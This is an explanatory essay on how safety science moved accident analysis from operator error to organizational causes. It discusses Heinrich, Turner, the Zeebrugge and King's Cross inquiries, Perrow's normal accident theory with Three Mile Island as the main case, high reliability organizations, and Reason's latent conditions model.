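# How Safety Science Brings Organizational Causes into Accident Analysis

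## From operator error to organizational causes

An accident analysis is an attempt to work out why an accident happened and what would make the next one less likely. Safety researchers define an accident as an unplanned event that causes a loss people care about, such as a death, an injury, or damage to property or a mission. For much of the twentieth century, analysts usually considered the job finished once they had found the mistake of a driver, pilot or machine operator. Since about 1980, they have increasingly also examined people who never touched the controls, such as the managers who set the schedule and budget, the executives who chose what to reward, and the regulators who permitted a practice. They look for organizational causes, which are decisions, structures, incentives or habits of a company, agency or regulator without which the accident would have been less likely.

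### What an analysis takes in and puts out

Investigators use wreckage, recorder data, documents (such as maintenance logs, rosters and memos), and testimony from survivors, staff and managers. Their choice of material limits what they can find. A team that impounds the engine and interviews only the crew will not learn what happened at a board meeting two years earlier. Investigators then publish findings of fact, such as that a valve was open, along with a judgement about causes and recommendations to those who could make changes.

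Permanent bodies such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States routinely investigate accidents. After a disaster that shakes the public, a government may appoint a judge or senior lawyer to hold a public inquiry. Companies also investigate their own accidents, mostly in private. They have the best access to the facts but also the most to lose from some of them. Academic researchers tend to come last and rely on existing reports, so they inherit the earlier investigators' decisions about what to ask.

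### Heinrich's dominoes

The older practice had a theory behind it, which H. W. Heinrich, who spent most of his career at the Travelers insurance company, set out in *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He described an accident as part of a row of falling dominoes, each knocking over the next. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) lists the five dominoes: ancestry and social environment; worker fault; an unsafe act together with a mechanical or physical hazard; the accident; and the damage or injury. The third was the obvious one to remove, because an employer can do little about a worker's ancestry and the fourth is the accident itself. Heinrich attributed 88 percent of accidents to people's unsafe acts, a figure that safety officers repeated for decades. He attributed another 2 percent to acts of God, which left 10 percent for unsafe machinery and surroundings.

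Heinrich's domino sequence leaves out the employer. The "social environment" in the first domino is where the worker grew up, and the "fault" in the second is a trait such as recklessness or bad temper. The safety engineer Manuele (2017) objects that applied psychology dominates Heinrich's selection of causes. An analyst who starts from the worker's psychology will tend to find the cause in the worker. But SAFTENG's *Book review*, part of a series written in Heinrich's defense, describes *Industrial Accident Prevention* as primarily a book about management. Both readings can be right. Heinrich did tell managers that preventing accidents was their job, but in the domino sequence he hardly considered that they might have created the causes they were supposed to remove.

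This picture easily leads investigators to stop at the operator. An investigator who reasons backwards from the accident soon meets a human act that departed from procedure. The act is recent and easy to prove, and retraining or dismissing the person is cheap. Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, notes that the same chain-of-events logic underlies most of the engineer's standard tools, including fault tree analysis, in which an analyst works down from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Such tools work well for broken components and for human errors in fairly simple systems, but they handle other causes poorly. Analysts filed whatever they could not tie to a broken component under "human error", a category that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel called a garbage can.

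Later figures show that this category can include much more than operator error. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American nuclear industry body, sorted the 387 root causes it had found in 180 reports of significant events at power plants. It attributed 52 percent of them to human performance. Within that 52 percent, the largest group, at 43 percent, was deficient procedures or documentation, while failures to follow procedures made up only 16 percent. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of all the root causes. These figures don't refute Heinrich's 88 percent, because nuclear plants in the 1980s differed from factories in the 1920s. They do show that attributing an event to human error is different from attributing it to the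 operator, since people also write the deficient procedures.

### Turner and the incubation period

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, made the first sustained case against ending accident analysis at the operator. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three British disasters. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. In 1968 an express train hit a road transporter carrying a huge transformer over a level crossing at Hixon. In 1973 a fire destroyed the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man. Turner then widened the study to 11 years of British accident inquiries and published the results in *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978.

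Turner found in the reports that things had been going wrong for a long time before each disaster, and nobody had connected them. He called this the incubation period. It begins from ordinary conditions, when people share certain beliefs about the dangers around them and take precautions to match. Then events that don't fit those beliefs accumulate, unseen or misread. Eventually something triggers the disaster and exposes the gap between what people believed and how things were. Damage follows, then rescue, and finally what Turner called cultural readjustment, when an inquiry is held and people revise their beliefs and rules.

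Turner explains accidents mainly by showing why their warning signs go unnoticed. Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023), in *Barry Turner*, set out four groups of reasons. The first is fixed beliefs, which lead an organization to disregard complaints from outsiders or to focus on a lesser danger that distracts it from a greater one. At Aberfan, the local council had written to the National Coal Board years before the slide about the danger to the school from the waste above it. At Hixon, the transporter's crew were watching the clearance beneath the overhead electric wires as they drove at walking pace over a crossing that gave less than half a minute's warning of a train. Second, information gets lost in complicated situations, particularly where several organizations each hold part of it or strangers come onto the site. Third, precautions fall out of date, so people break rules they have never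 heard of or no longer take seriously. Fourth, people are reluctant to fear the worst and play down a danger even as it emerges.

Turner concluded that the operator's slip matters little in a disaster that develops this way. Where many predisposing factors have accumulated, he wrote, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant", since some other error would also have triggered the disaster. He also thought that one person rarely has the means to cause a disaster in a place that people believe to be safe, because doing so takes time and the resources of a large organization.

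Turner read reports on disasters, and in hindsight almost any organization will seem to have overlooked some warnings. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, in a passage that Bills and colleagues reproduce, complained that accident investigators examine only the systems that failed and never those with the same characteristics that have not. Turner's cases therefore show that ignored warnings are common before disasters, but not how often organizations ignore such warnings without a disaster following. One would need to know that to use an incubation period to predict disasters. The idea has lasted despite this limitation, and *Drifting into failure* (2014), a paper on the dynamics of incubation, presents a period of slowly growing and mostly unrecognized risk before an accident as standard ergonomic theory.

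### Zeebrugge and King's Cross

Official reports moved the same way, and two British inquiries of the late 1980s made the change hard to miss.

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took water onto the car deck and capsized within minutes. The British government's case page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, while the formal report had confirmed 188. An investigator looking only for operator error would have found it quickly. The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who was supposed to make sure they were shut, had gone up to the bridge, and the captain sailed without asking whether they were closed.

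Mr Justice Sheen, who held the inquiry, established all this and then examined the company's role. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and under the ship's working system he assumed all was well unless told otherwise. Company orders required the chief officer to be on the bridge at about the time he should have been watching the doors. Managers ashore had pressed crews to leave Zeebrugge early. Another of the company's ferries had gone to sea with its doors open in 1983, and managers responded sarcastically when captains asked for an indicator light on the bridge. Sheen concluded that the underlying faults lay higher up in the company, which suffered from "the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

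In November 1987 a fire under a wooden escalator at King's Cross station, on the London Underground, killed 31 people. A passenger had most probably dropped a lit match, which fell through a gap onto grease and rubbish beneath the steps, so there was no operator error for the analysis to start from. Desmond Fennell, the barrister who led the inquiry and reported in 1988, asked why the grease was there and why the staff could do so little once it caught fire. Escalator fires had been frequent enough for staff to have a milder word for them, "smouldering", and managers regarded them as unavoidable on such an old railway. Few of the staff had proper fire training, and nobody turned on the water-fog equipment under the escalator. Responsibility for safety was split between departments and nobody oversaw all of it, so recommendations from earlier fires had lapsed.

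Reason saw the two inquiries as a dramatic reversal of the usual practice, because they treated the staff on the spot as having inherited defects that other people had made. "Reversal" is a little strong, since the Aberfan tribunal had blamed the National Coal Board for that disaster in 1967. But the wider search had practical consequences. An analysis that ended with a sleeping seaman could have recommended little more than better discipline. The Sheen report was followed by the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations (Hansard, 1990). After the Fennell report, the government committed £266 million over three years to carrying out the recommendations, according to Hansard's record of the debate on the King's Cross report.

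### Cause, condition and blame

Sheen and Fennell both described things far from the scene as causes. On the usual test, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers call this a counterfactual test and lawyers call it a "but for" test. The assistant bosun would have closed the doors if he had been awake, and the captain would have stayed in port if a light on the bridge had shown that they were open. The assistant bosun's sleep and the missing light both pass the test, so there is no point in asking which was *the* cause of the capsize. Reason calls such factors "necessary but singly insufficient".

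The test is often hard to apply to organizational matters. A larger crew or a looser timetable would have improved the *Herald*'s odds, but nobody can show that either would have saved it. The definition of an organizational cause therefore requires only that the accident would have been less likely without it. Analysts also use a looser term, contributing factor, for any condition or action that raised the chance or the severity of an accident, whether or not the accident depended on it. The drawbacks of the looser standard are that it is easier to meet and that competent analysts can disagree about whether a given budget cut meets it.

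The test also counts too many things as causes. Without oxygen there would have been no fire at King's Cross, and without passengers there would have been no deaths, but inquiries treat both as background conditions. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people treat deliberate human acts and departures from the normal course of events as causes, and everything else as conditions. What is normal depends on who is judging. The Underground's managers saw greasy escalators and occasional smouldering as part of running an old railway, so to them the match was the cause and the grease was a condition. Fennell judged the grease by what a careful railway would have tolerated, so he counted it as a cause. In many disputes about organizational causes, both sides agree on a fact, such as a tight schedule, but disagree about whether it is normal.

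To explain an accident, an analyst has to show what made a difference to it. To blame someone for it, the analyst also has to show that the person had a duty, knew or should have known of the danger, and could have acted otherwise. Findings about cause and blame can therefore differ. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. Qureshi reports that a series of investigations found no culprit, although they could explain a good deal by how the command had organized its work. At Zeebrugge, Sheen placed the underlying faults with the company but suspended the certificates of the captain and the chief officer. A later prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed.

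Britain set up its Marine Accident Investigation Branch as a result of the *Herald* case, and tasked its inspectors with preventing accidents, not deciding liability. Turner had urged similar restraint towards managers, warning against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. He wanted analysts to study the procedures and habits within which administrators have to work. An analyst who merely blames a careless director instead of a careless seaman still attributes the accident to individual carelessness.

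Four approaches have done most to replace operator error as an explanation for accidents, and each describes the organization's role differently. Perrow, who developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, focused on structure. He argued that in some systems the parts are so entangled, and there is so little slack, that small failures combine faster than anyone can understand or stop them. Reason focused on weakened defences, arguing that managers and designers leave gaps in a system's protections that go unnoticed until a local slip or fault exposes them. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, focused on culture. She argued that a group of conscientious people can gradually come to accept as normal the evidence that should alarm them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer, focused on control. In her account, an accident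 happens when the people, organizations and devices that should keep a system within safe limits, from the legislature down to the operator or the software, fail to do so.

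## Accidents built into complex and tightly coupled systems

Charles Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents before 1979, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Then the presidential commission on Three Mile Island asked him for a paper on the organizational side of the accident. He came to believe that the operators' mistakes explained very little of the accident, and that even the best-run plant of that kind could be expected to have a similar one eventually. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he extended this claim to a class of technologies, which he expected to have occasional serious accidents however hard people tried to prevent them.

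Perrow used "normal" to mean inherent in the system, so a normal accident can still be rare. He compared such accidents to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

### Complexity, coupling and the chart

Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and people, so engineers add backups and alarms. Perrow studied what happens when two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way that nobody foresaw and defeat the backups. Such combinations are more likely when a system is complex, and people have a harder time stopping the damage from spreading when it is also tightly coupled.

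The first property, interactive complexity, means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists some features that produce it: unrelated equipment sits close together, one component serves several functions, feedback loops run between subsystems, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, because a fault in either stage can disturb the other. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear. On an assembly line, for example, work piles up behind a broken machine, and the cause is easy to see.

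The second property, tight coupling, means a system has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. The steps cannot wait, they have to happen in a fixed order, and the only buffers are the ones the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can improvise. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can come back next week.

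Perrow charted whole industries by their complexity and coupling. The table gives one or two examples from each cell of the chart, with the kind of authority he thought each cell needed.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways: centralized authority | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft: centralized and decentralized authority at once |
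| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices: either will work | Universities, research firms: decentralized authority |

A dam shows why the theory needs both complexity and tight coupling. It is tightly coupled, so when one part gives way the rest may quickly follow, but an engineer can easily understand what went wrong. Perrow called this a component failure accident. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot follow at the time. Perrow expected system accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he accepted that component failure accidents are vastly more common in all kinds of systems.

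The usual methods of risk analysis deal much better with single component failures than with combinations of failures. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that an analyst can go through the components one at a time and ask how each might fail, but cannot do the same for combinations, because there are soon too many to check. A plant with 1,000 valves has 1,000 ways for a single valve to be in the wrong position, about half a million ways for two to be, and about 166 million ways for three.

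### Three Mile Island, failure by failure

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two main water circuits. Water in the first ran through the reactor core under high pressure and carried heat to the second, where water boiled and the steam drove the turbine. The following account relies mostly on Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the second circuit stopped. A faulty check valve probably triggered the stoppage by letting water into the polisher, the equipment that purifies the circuit's water. The polisher had shut the plant down twice before.

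Emergency pumps started, but two valves on their pipes were closed because workers had shut them for a routine test and had not reopened them. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and operators testified that they expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times for no good reason. Without fresh water, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 in one rival design. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had a commercial reason for this tight coupling, since its design allowed the reactor to keep running when the turbine stopped.

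Heat and pressure now built up in the first circuit. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure and then stuck open, so the water cooling the reactor began to escape. The same kind of valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants and once before in this unit.

The plant had added an indicator for the valve after that earlier failure, but it showed only whether a signal had been sent to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. It now showed the valve as closed. The operators could have checked the drain pipe for signs of escaping coolant, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so they could no longer trust readings from the pipe.

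Perrow counted these as the four failures behind the accident. Three had happened before, the fourth involved a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they produced readings that made no sense. High-pressure pumps had come on automatically to replace the lost water. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators watched the pressurizer, a tank connected to the first circuit. Its level should have fallen in a leak, but it rose because steam forming in the core was pushing water into it, while the pressure in the core dropped. The operators had learned to fear "going solid", which means letting the pressurizer fill completely and lose its ability to control the pressure. They therefore cut back the high-pressure pumps, thinking they had too much water when the core was about to run dry.

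Little else in the control room helped them. So many alarms were sounding that they turned some off. The computer printout jammed and at one point ran an hour and a half late. It eventually showed 285 degrees where the operators had read 230. Perrow suspected that they had misread the display because the higher figure didn't fit what they believed was happening. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out the problem. According to the National Academies chapter on the accident, closing a block valve stopped the loss of water. By then the damage was severe. More than half of the core melted, though the containment building held.

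The presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed, and traced the errors to poor equipment design, displays, procedures and training. Perrow went further and questioned whether cutting back the pumps had been an error at all, except in hindsight. The operators had done what they had been trained to do, and some experts at Babcock & Wilcox shared their fear of going solid. After the accident the company told plants to keep the pumps running. Within months those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the company replaced them with ones closer to the originals. This is good evidence for Perrow's view, since even engineers with time to think could not write a rule that was safe in every such case.

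### The decision to build

In what Perrow considered the purest kind of system accident, nobody, including the managers, has done anything seriously wrong. His theory still brings management, and so organizational causes, into accident analysis through an argument about authority, which SINTEF sets out in steps.

A complex system keeps producing situations that no rulebook covers. The people closest to the equipment have the best chance of understanding these situations, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgment. A tightly coupled system needs a fast, coordinated response. There is no time for discussion, and an improvised action in one place can cause trouble in another, so someone at the top has to make the decisions or have drilled everyone in advance. A system with both properties needs both local freedom and central control, and Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible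 for one organization to provide them. He found that managers usually lean towards central control, which leaves them poorly equipped to handle unexpected events.

If such a system cannot be run safely, the important decision is whether to build it. Perrow pointed out that companies often choose complexity and tight coupling to save money. The American nuclear industry enlarged a navy reactor design to gain economies of scale. Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient. Perrow wanted owners and governments to simplify dangerous systems, loosen their coupling or move them away from cities. Where that was impossible and an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he wanted them to abandon the technology. In 1984 he listed nuclear power and nuclear weapons as technologies to abandon.

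Managers also contribute by pushing for output, which makes small failures more frequent and gives them more opportunities to combine. Perrow thought this pressure made such accidents more likely but was not their underlying cause. On his theory, a company under no commercial pressure would still have system accidents if it ran a large reactor of the American type.

### Organizations that rarely fail

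Researchers around Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley thought some organizations had solved Perrow's dilemma. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations in which serious accidents seemed surprisingly rare, and called them high reliability organizations. La Porte and Paula Consolini titled their 1991 paper "Working in Practice but Not in Theory". The best-known example was the flight deck of a carrier, where a mostly very young crew lands jets on a short, moving runway among fuel and live bombs. In a six-month deployment, a carrier typically completed more than 10,000 landings without an accident.

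The researchers' explanation was that authority on a carrier shifts with the situation. In routine work the crew follow the hierarchy, but when the pace rises or something goes wrong, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. The psychologist Karl Weick added that a strong shared culture can substitute for central control, because people who have absorbed the same assumptions will make compatible decisions without waiting for orders. Weick and his colleagues later described such organizations as preoccupied with failure and reluctant to accept simple explanations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who summarized the school as believing that a well-designed organization can make up for the failings of the people in it. Sagan distinguished this belief from a naive faith in perfectly rational people.

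This answers Perrow only if the systems are both complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) denies that they are. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors with limited handovers between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake in time. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights in bad weather. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that these organizations operate with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is close to the opposite of what Perrow meant by complexity. The 2011 paper adds that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. If the paper is right, the carriers and control towers are evidence for Perrow's view. Perrow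 had himself described air traffic control as a system that people had made safer by loosening its coupling.

Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 study of American nuclear weapons. The weapons looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, because none had ever detonated by accident. Sagan went through the records of accidents and near misses, including many from the Cuban missile crisis. One night in October 1962, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors believing that a war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway.

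Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. The alarm in Wisconsin was a safety measure, and he found other safety devices and backups that had also created dangers. He also found that the military often failed to learn from its near misses, because units had reasons to protect themselves and sometimes drew the lesson that suited them. Still, the evidence can support either side. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues remark in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that one reader will see a country that was repeatedly lucky and another will see defenses that held every time. Sagan showed that the system came closer to disaster than its managers admitted. That counts against the more confident claims of the high reliability school, but it doesn't establish that a disaster was inevitable.

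### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins challenged Perrow's theory on the case it should explain best. He argued that ordinary management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, explain the accident. His explanation is close to Turner's account of disasters, in which the warnings exist but nobody puts them together.

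Perrow's 1981 article contains much of the evidence for this view. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators saw the level in the pressurizer rise and cut back the high-pressure pumps, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. The reactor escaped damage because it was running at about nine percent of capacity and the operators soon found the fault. An engineer whom Babcock & Wilcox sent to investigate wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. His superior took up the matter, and the memo moved slowly to the customer service division, where it stopped. Months later, an engineer asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler. The manager said something to the effect that there was no problem and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the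 engineer unsure what he had meant. The company sent out the warning after the Three Mile Island accident.

A second warning came from Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, who described how operators could misread the pressurizer and uncover the core. His report reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. The company took nine months to reply that it had already considered these matters.

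Perrow knew all this and still called the accident unforeseeable. He pointed out that American nuclear plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and that people could identify the ones that mattered only in hindsight. He also agreed with the manager at Babcock & Wilcox, who insisted that there had been no failure to communicate and that the memo had been a low priority, behind work on new safety standards.

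The point about hindsight is fair for the 2,000 reports but weaker for the memo. By then an engineer had picked out the event, identified the dangerous action and proposed a cheap remedy, and his colleagues kept asking about it. Answering them did not require foreseeing strange combinations of failures, so Hopkins has the better case here. The later trouble with the revised instructions suggests that a prompt warning might not have prevented every accident of this type, but it could well have prevented this one. According to the National Academies chapter, another management problem was that the industry and its regulators had never settled who was fundamentally responsible for the plant's safety.

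Hopkins had already made a broader case against the theory in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), objecting that it covers only a very small class of accidents, defines its concepts badly, and offers policymakers little help. Perrow conceded a good deal of the first point. He wrote that *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not really system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. He later refused to call the 2008 financial crisis an accident at all. Even if the theory is correct within its limits, its use is narrow because it leaves out most of the famous technological disasters.

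Hopkins's work on the 1998 explosion at Exxon's gas plant in Longford, Australia, illustrates his alternative to Perrow's theory. Perrow's chart marks gas plants as dangerous. But according to *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), the investigation found that the company had left gaps in its hazard studies, the structured exercises in which engineers imagine what could go wrong and plan for it, even though its parent was already doing such studies elsewhere. Managers can fill those gaps without abandoning gas plants.

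Hopkins also objected to how Sagan and others had extended the theory. Sagan had added group interests and the limits of human reasoning to Perrow's two properties, and Perrow welcomed the additions. Hopkins replied that they replace the theory. If the military failed to learn because units were protecting themselves, then those units' interests explain the failure, and it is no longer clear what complexity and coupling contribute.

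### Testing the theory

Perrow's chart implies that industries in the complex and tightly coupled cell should have more accidents than others, but Leveson and colleagues object that they often do not. Commercial aircraft are in that cell and have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which Perrow placed much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow could answer that miners die in component failure accidents, which the chart was never meant to predict. This answer works only if analysts can tell component failure accidents from system accidents without looking at the outcome. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged how complex and coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents.

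Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was also wrong to classify whole industries. Engineers choose how tightly to couple a particular design, and spacecraft designers often choose loose coupling, although Perrow's chart classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled. Making a system safer also doesn't always make it more complex. Perrow was pessimistic largely because of backups, which do add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or remove a connection. Leveson and colleagues separately criticize both schools for treating safety and reliability as the same thing.

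It is hard to say what evidence would refute Perrow's theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a long record without an accident does not rule out an accident tomorrow, and that analysts can often choose whether an event counts as a normal accident by where they draw the system's boundary. Perrow did make a numerical prediction in 1981, when he counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in the history of American nuclear power and expected about 16 more in the next five years. No American power reactor melted down in that time, but "near accidents" is too loose a term for this to show whether he was right.

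Few people have tested normal accident theory statistically. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997, using accidental releases of hazardous substances to measure how reliably each operated. This design avoids a weakness of case studies because it doesn't start from disasters. Wolf treated the resources available to each refinery as an organizational factor tied to coupling, reasoning that a plant with little to spare has less slack. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and releases (p = .01). If there were no real relationship, a pattern this strong would appear in about one in a hundred such samples.

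"Validated" is too strong a word for this result, because many chemical releases are simple component failures, and a refinery that is short of money may also be badly maintained, which would produce more leaks whether or not Perrow was right about coupling. Perrow had described tight coupling mainly as a feature of the technology, settled when somebody decides to build it. Wolf suggested that it can also have an organizational cause, because managers can create it through their budgets. If so, a plant can become more tightly coupled long after it opens, without any change to its design.

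## Latent conditions that managers create

Perrow thought the most important decision was whether to build a dangerous system at all. Wolf's refinery study offers some evidence that managers keep changing how dangerous a plant is for as long as it runs, through their spending decisions. Reason built his model of accidents around these later decisions.

Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace James Reason's interest in error to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he was making tea, his cat howled to be fed, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. He started collecting such slips, and soon had his wife and students doing the same. After the disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, investigators kept finding decisions that managers had made long before anyone at the controls slipped. A theory of slips could not account for those decisions.

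### Active failures and resident pathogens

In his 1990 paper, Reason divided human contributions to accidents into active and latent failures. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by someone on the front line, such as a pilot or control room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action that may cause no damage for years, until it combines with a trigger such as an active failure or a technical fault. Designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff create most latent failures. The misleading valve indicator at Three Mile Island is a good example, because it did no harm until the valve stuck.

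Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", which people carry without falling ill until stress or a poison triggers disease. He argued that accidents become more likely as pathogens accumulate, and that people higher in an organization can create more of them. He also argued that complex, tightly coupled systems hold more pathogens, although a simple system may need fewer to fail because it has fewer defences. In his view, nobody can foresee every trigger, but someone with enough access and knowledge can find the pathogens beforehand, so safety staff can start looking for the causes of an accident before it happens.

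### One decision, five elements

Reason needed a model of a properly functioning organization before he could say where weaknesses arise. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, supplied it one evening in 1987. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes.

The planes stand for five elements Reason thought every productive system has. Decision makers are the designers and senior executives, who set goals and allocate money, equipment, people and time. Line management consists of the departments that carry out those decisions, such as operations, training and maintenance. Preconditions are what the work depends on, including reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce. Productive activities are the work itself. Defences are the safeguards against foreseeable harm.

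The *Herald of Free Enterprise* accident shows how a single decision can pass through all five. The company ran the ferry to a tight timetable with too few crew. Managers ashore carried this out by pressing ships to leave Zeebrugge early, under orders that required the chief officer to be in two places at once. On board, the timetable caused overwork and hurry, which are preconditions for a mistake. The productive activity was getting a loaded ferry out of port, and the crew left the bow doors open while doing it. A light on the bridge showing the position of the doors would have been a good defence against this mistake, but the ship had none. There was also a local trigger, because an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had left the ship low at the bow.

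Reason wrote that even a very well run organization will get many such decisions wrong, and he did not put this down to wicked executives. He thought organizations should therefore put their effort into noticing their errors and recovering from them. He also thought the errors tend to favor production over safety. Money spent on output brings quick and fairly certain results, while the best result of money spent on safety is that an accident doesn't happen. Chance plays such a large part in accidents that a manager can hardly tell whether the safety spending did any good. When bad news does arrive, managers can blame careless workers and point to all the safety devices they have installed.

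He also argued for starting at the top of the chain. Poor training is a general type of failure, and each mistake a badly trained person makes is one token of it. A single type can produce an almost endless variety of tokens, some of them bizarre, so a company that writes a new rule after each mistake will never finish. Fixing the training removes a whole class of mistakes that nobody could have listed in advance.

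### What the nuclear reports can show

Reason took his numerical evidence from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had listed 387 root causes from 180 event reports. He thought operators had initiated only about 8 percent of these causes. The institute attributed 52 percent to human performance, 33 percent to design deficiencies and 7 percent to manufacturing deficiencies. Reason added these shares and concluded that people had created at least 92 percent of the causes.

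He did not show how he reached the 8 percent, but it matches the share for failures to follow procedures. These made up 16 percent of the human performance problems, and 16 percent of 52 percent is about 8 percent. If the figure comes from there, it depends heavily on how the institute sorted its causes. Lack of knowledge or training made up another 18 percent of the human performance problems, and miscommunication 6 percent. Many of these must have come to light as something an operator did wrong. Counting all three groups against the operators raises their share to about 21 percent, which is still a minority but a much less striking one.

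The data provide less evidence about senior managers than Reason's argument requires. Deficient supervision and policy problems together made up 5 percent of the human performance problems, or under 3 percent of all root causes. Adding poor planning and scheduling raises the share of all root causes to about 8 percent, the same as his figure for the operators. The big groups were deficient design and deficient written procedures. A bad procedure may well result from an executive's decision to underfund the people who write procedures, but the institute's categories don't record that, so Reason had to infer it.

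The reports also came from a single, highly automated industry in 1983 and 1984, and they covered significant events, few of which can have been accidents, meaning events that cause serious loss. Nobody counted how often the same deficiencies were present when nothing happened, so the figures cannot show how much any of them raised the risk. Perrow complained of the same gap in studies of disasters generally. The sample does support the narrower conclusion that a safety programme aimed only at operators who ignored procedures would have left most of the causes on the list untouched.

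### From latent failure to Swiss cheese

Larouzee and Le Coze follow the model through each version Reason drew over ten years. In 1990 it showed Wreathall's planes one behind another, an arrangement taken from the nuclear industry's idea of defence in depth, in which engineers put several protections between a hazard and the public. By 1993 Reason had added a path that ran straight from management decisions to the defences. He had learned from reports on *Challenger* and other accidents that a disaster can happen without any active failure. A 1995 version stood upright and had double-headed arrows for feedback, but he soon dropped it. The version in his 1997 book had only hazards, defences and losses along the top, with a triangle underneath that traced the holes in the defences back through unsafe acts and the workplace to the organization.

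In the same period, "latent failure" became "latent condition" on Wreathall's advice. The old term implied that somebody had erred, but a weakness can exist without an error. Suppose a hospital can afford either new ventilators or an extra nurse at night, and after careful thought it buys the ventilators. The thin staffing at night is a weakness even if the choice was right. Every organization with a limited budget makes such choices, so it will always have latent conditions, and finding one does not by itself show that anybody was at fault. The new term is therefore fairer to managers, but it also makes the category very wide, since almost any decision leaves some weakness. Reason himself warned in 1997 that investigators might have gone too far in looking for distant causes.

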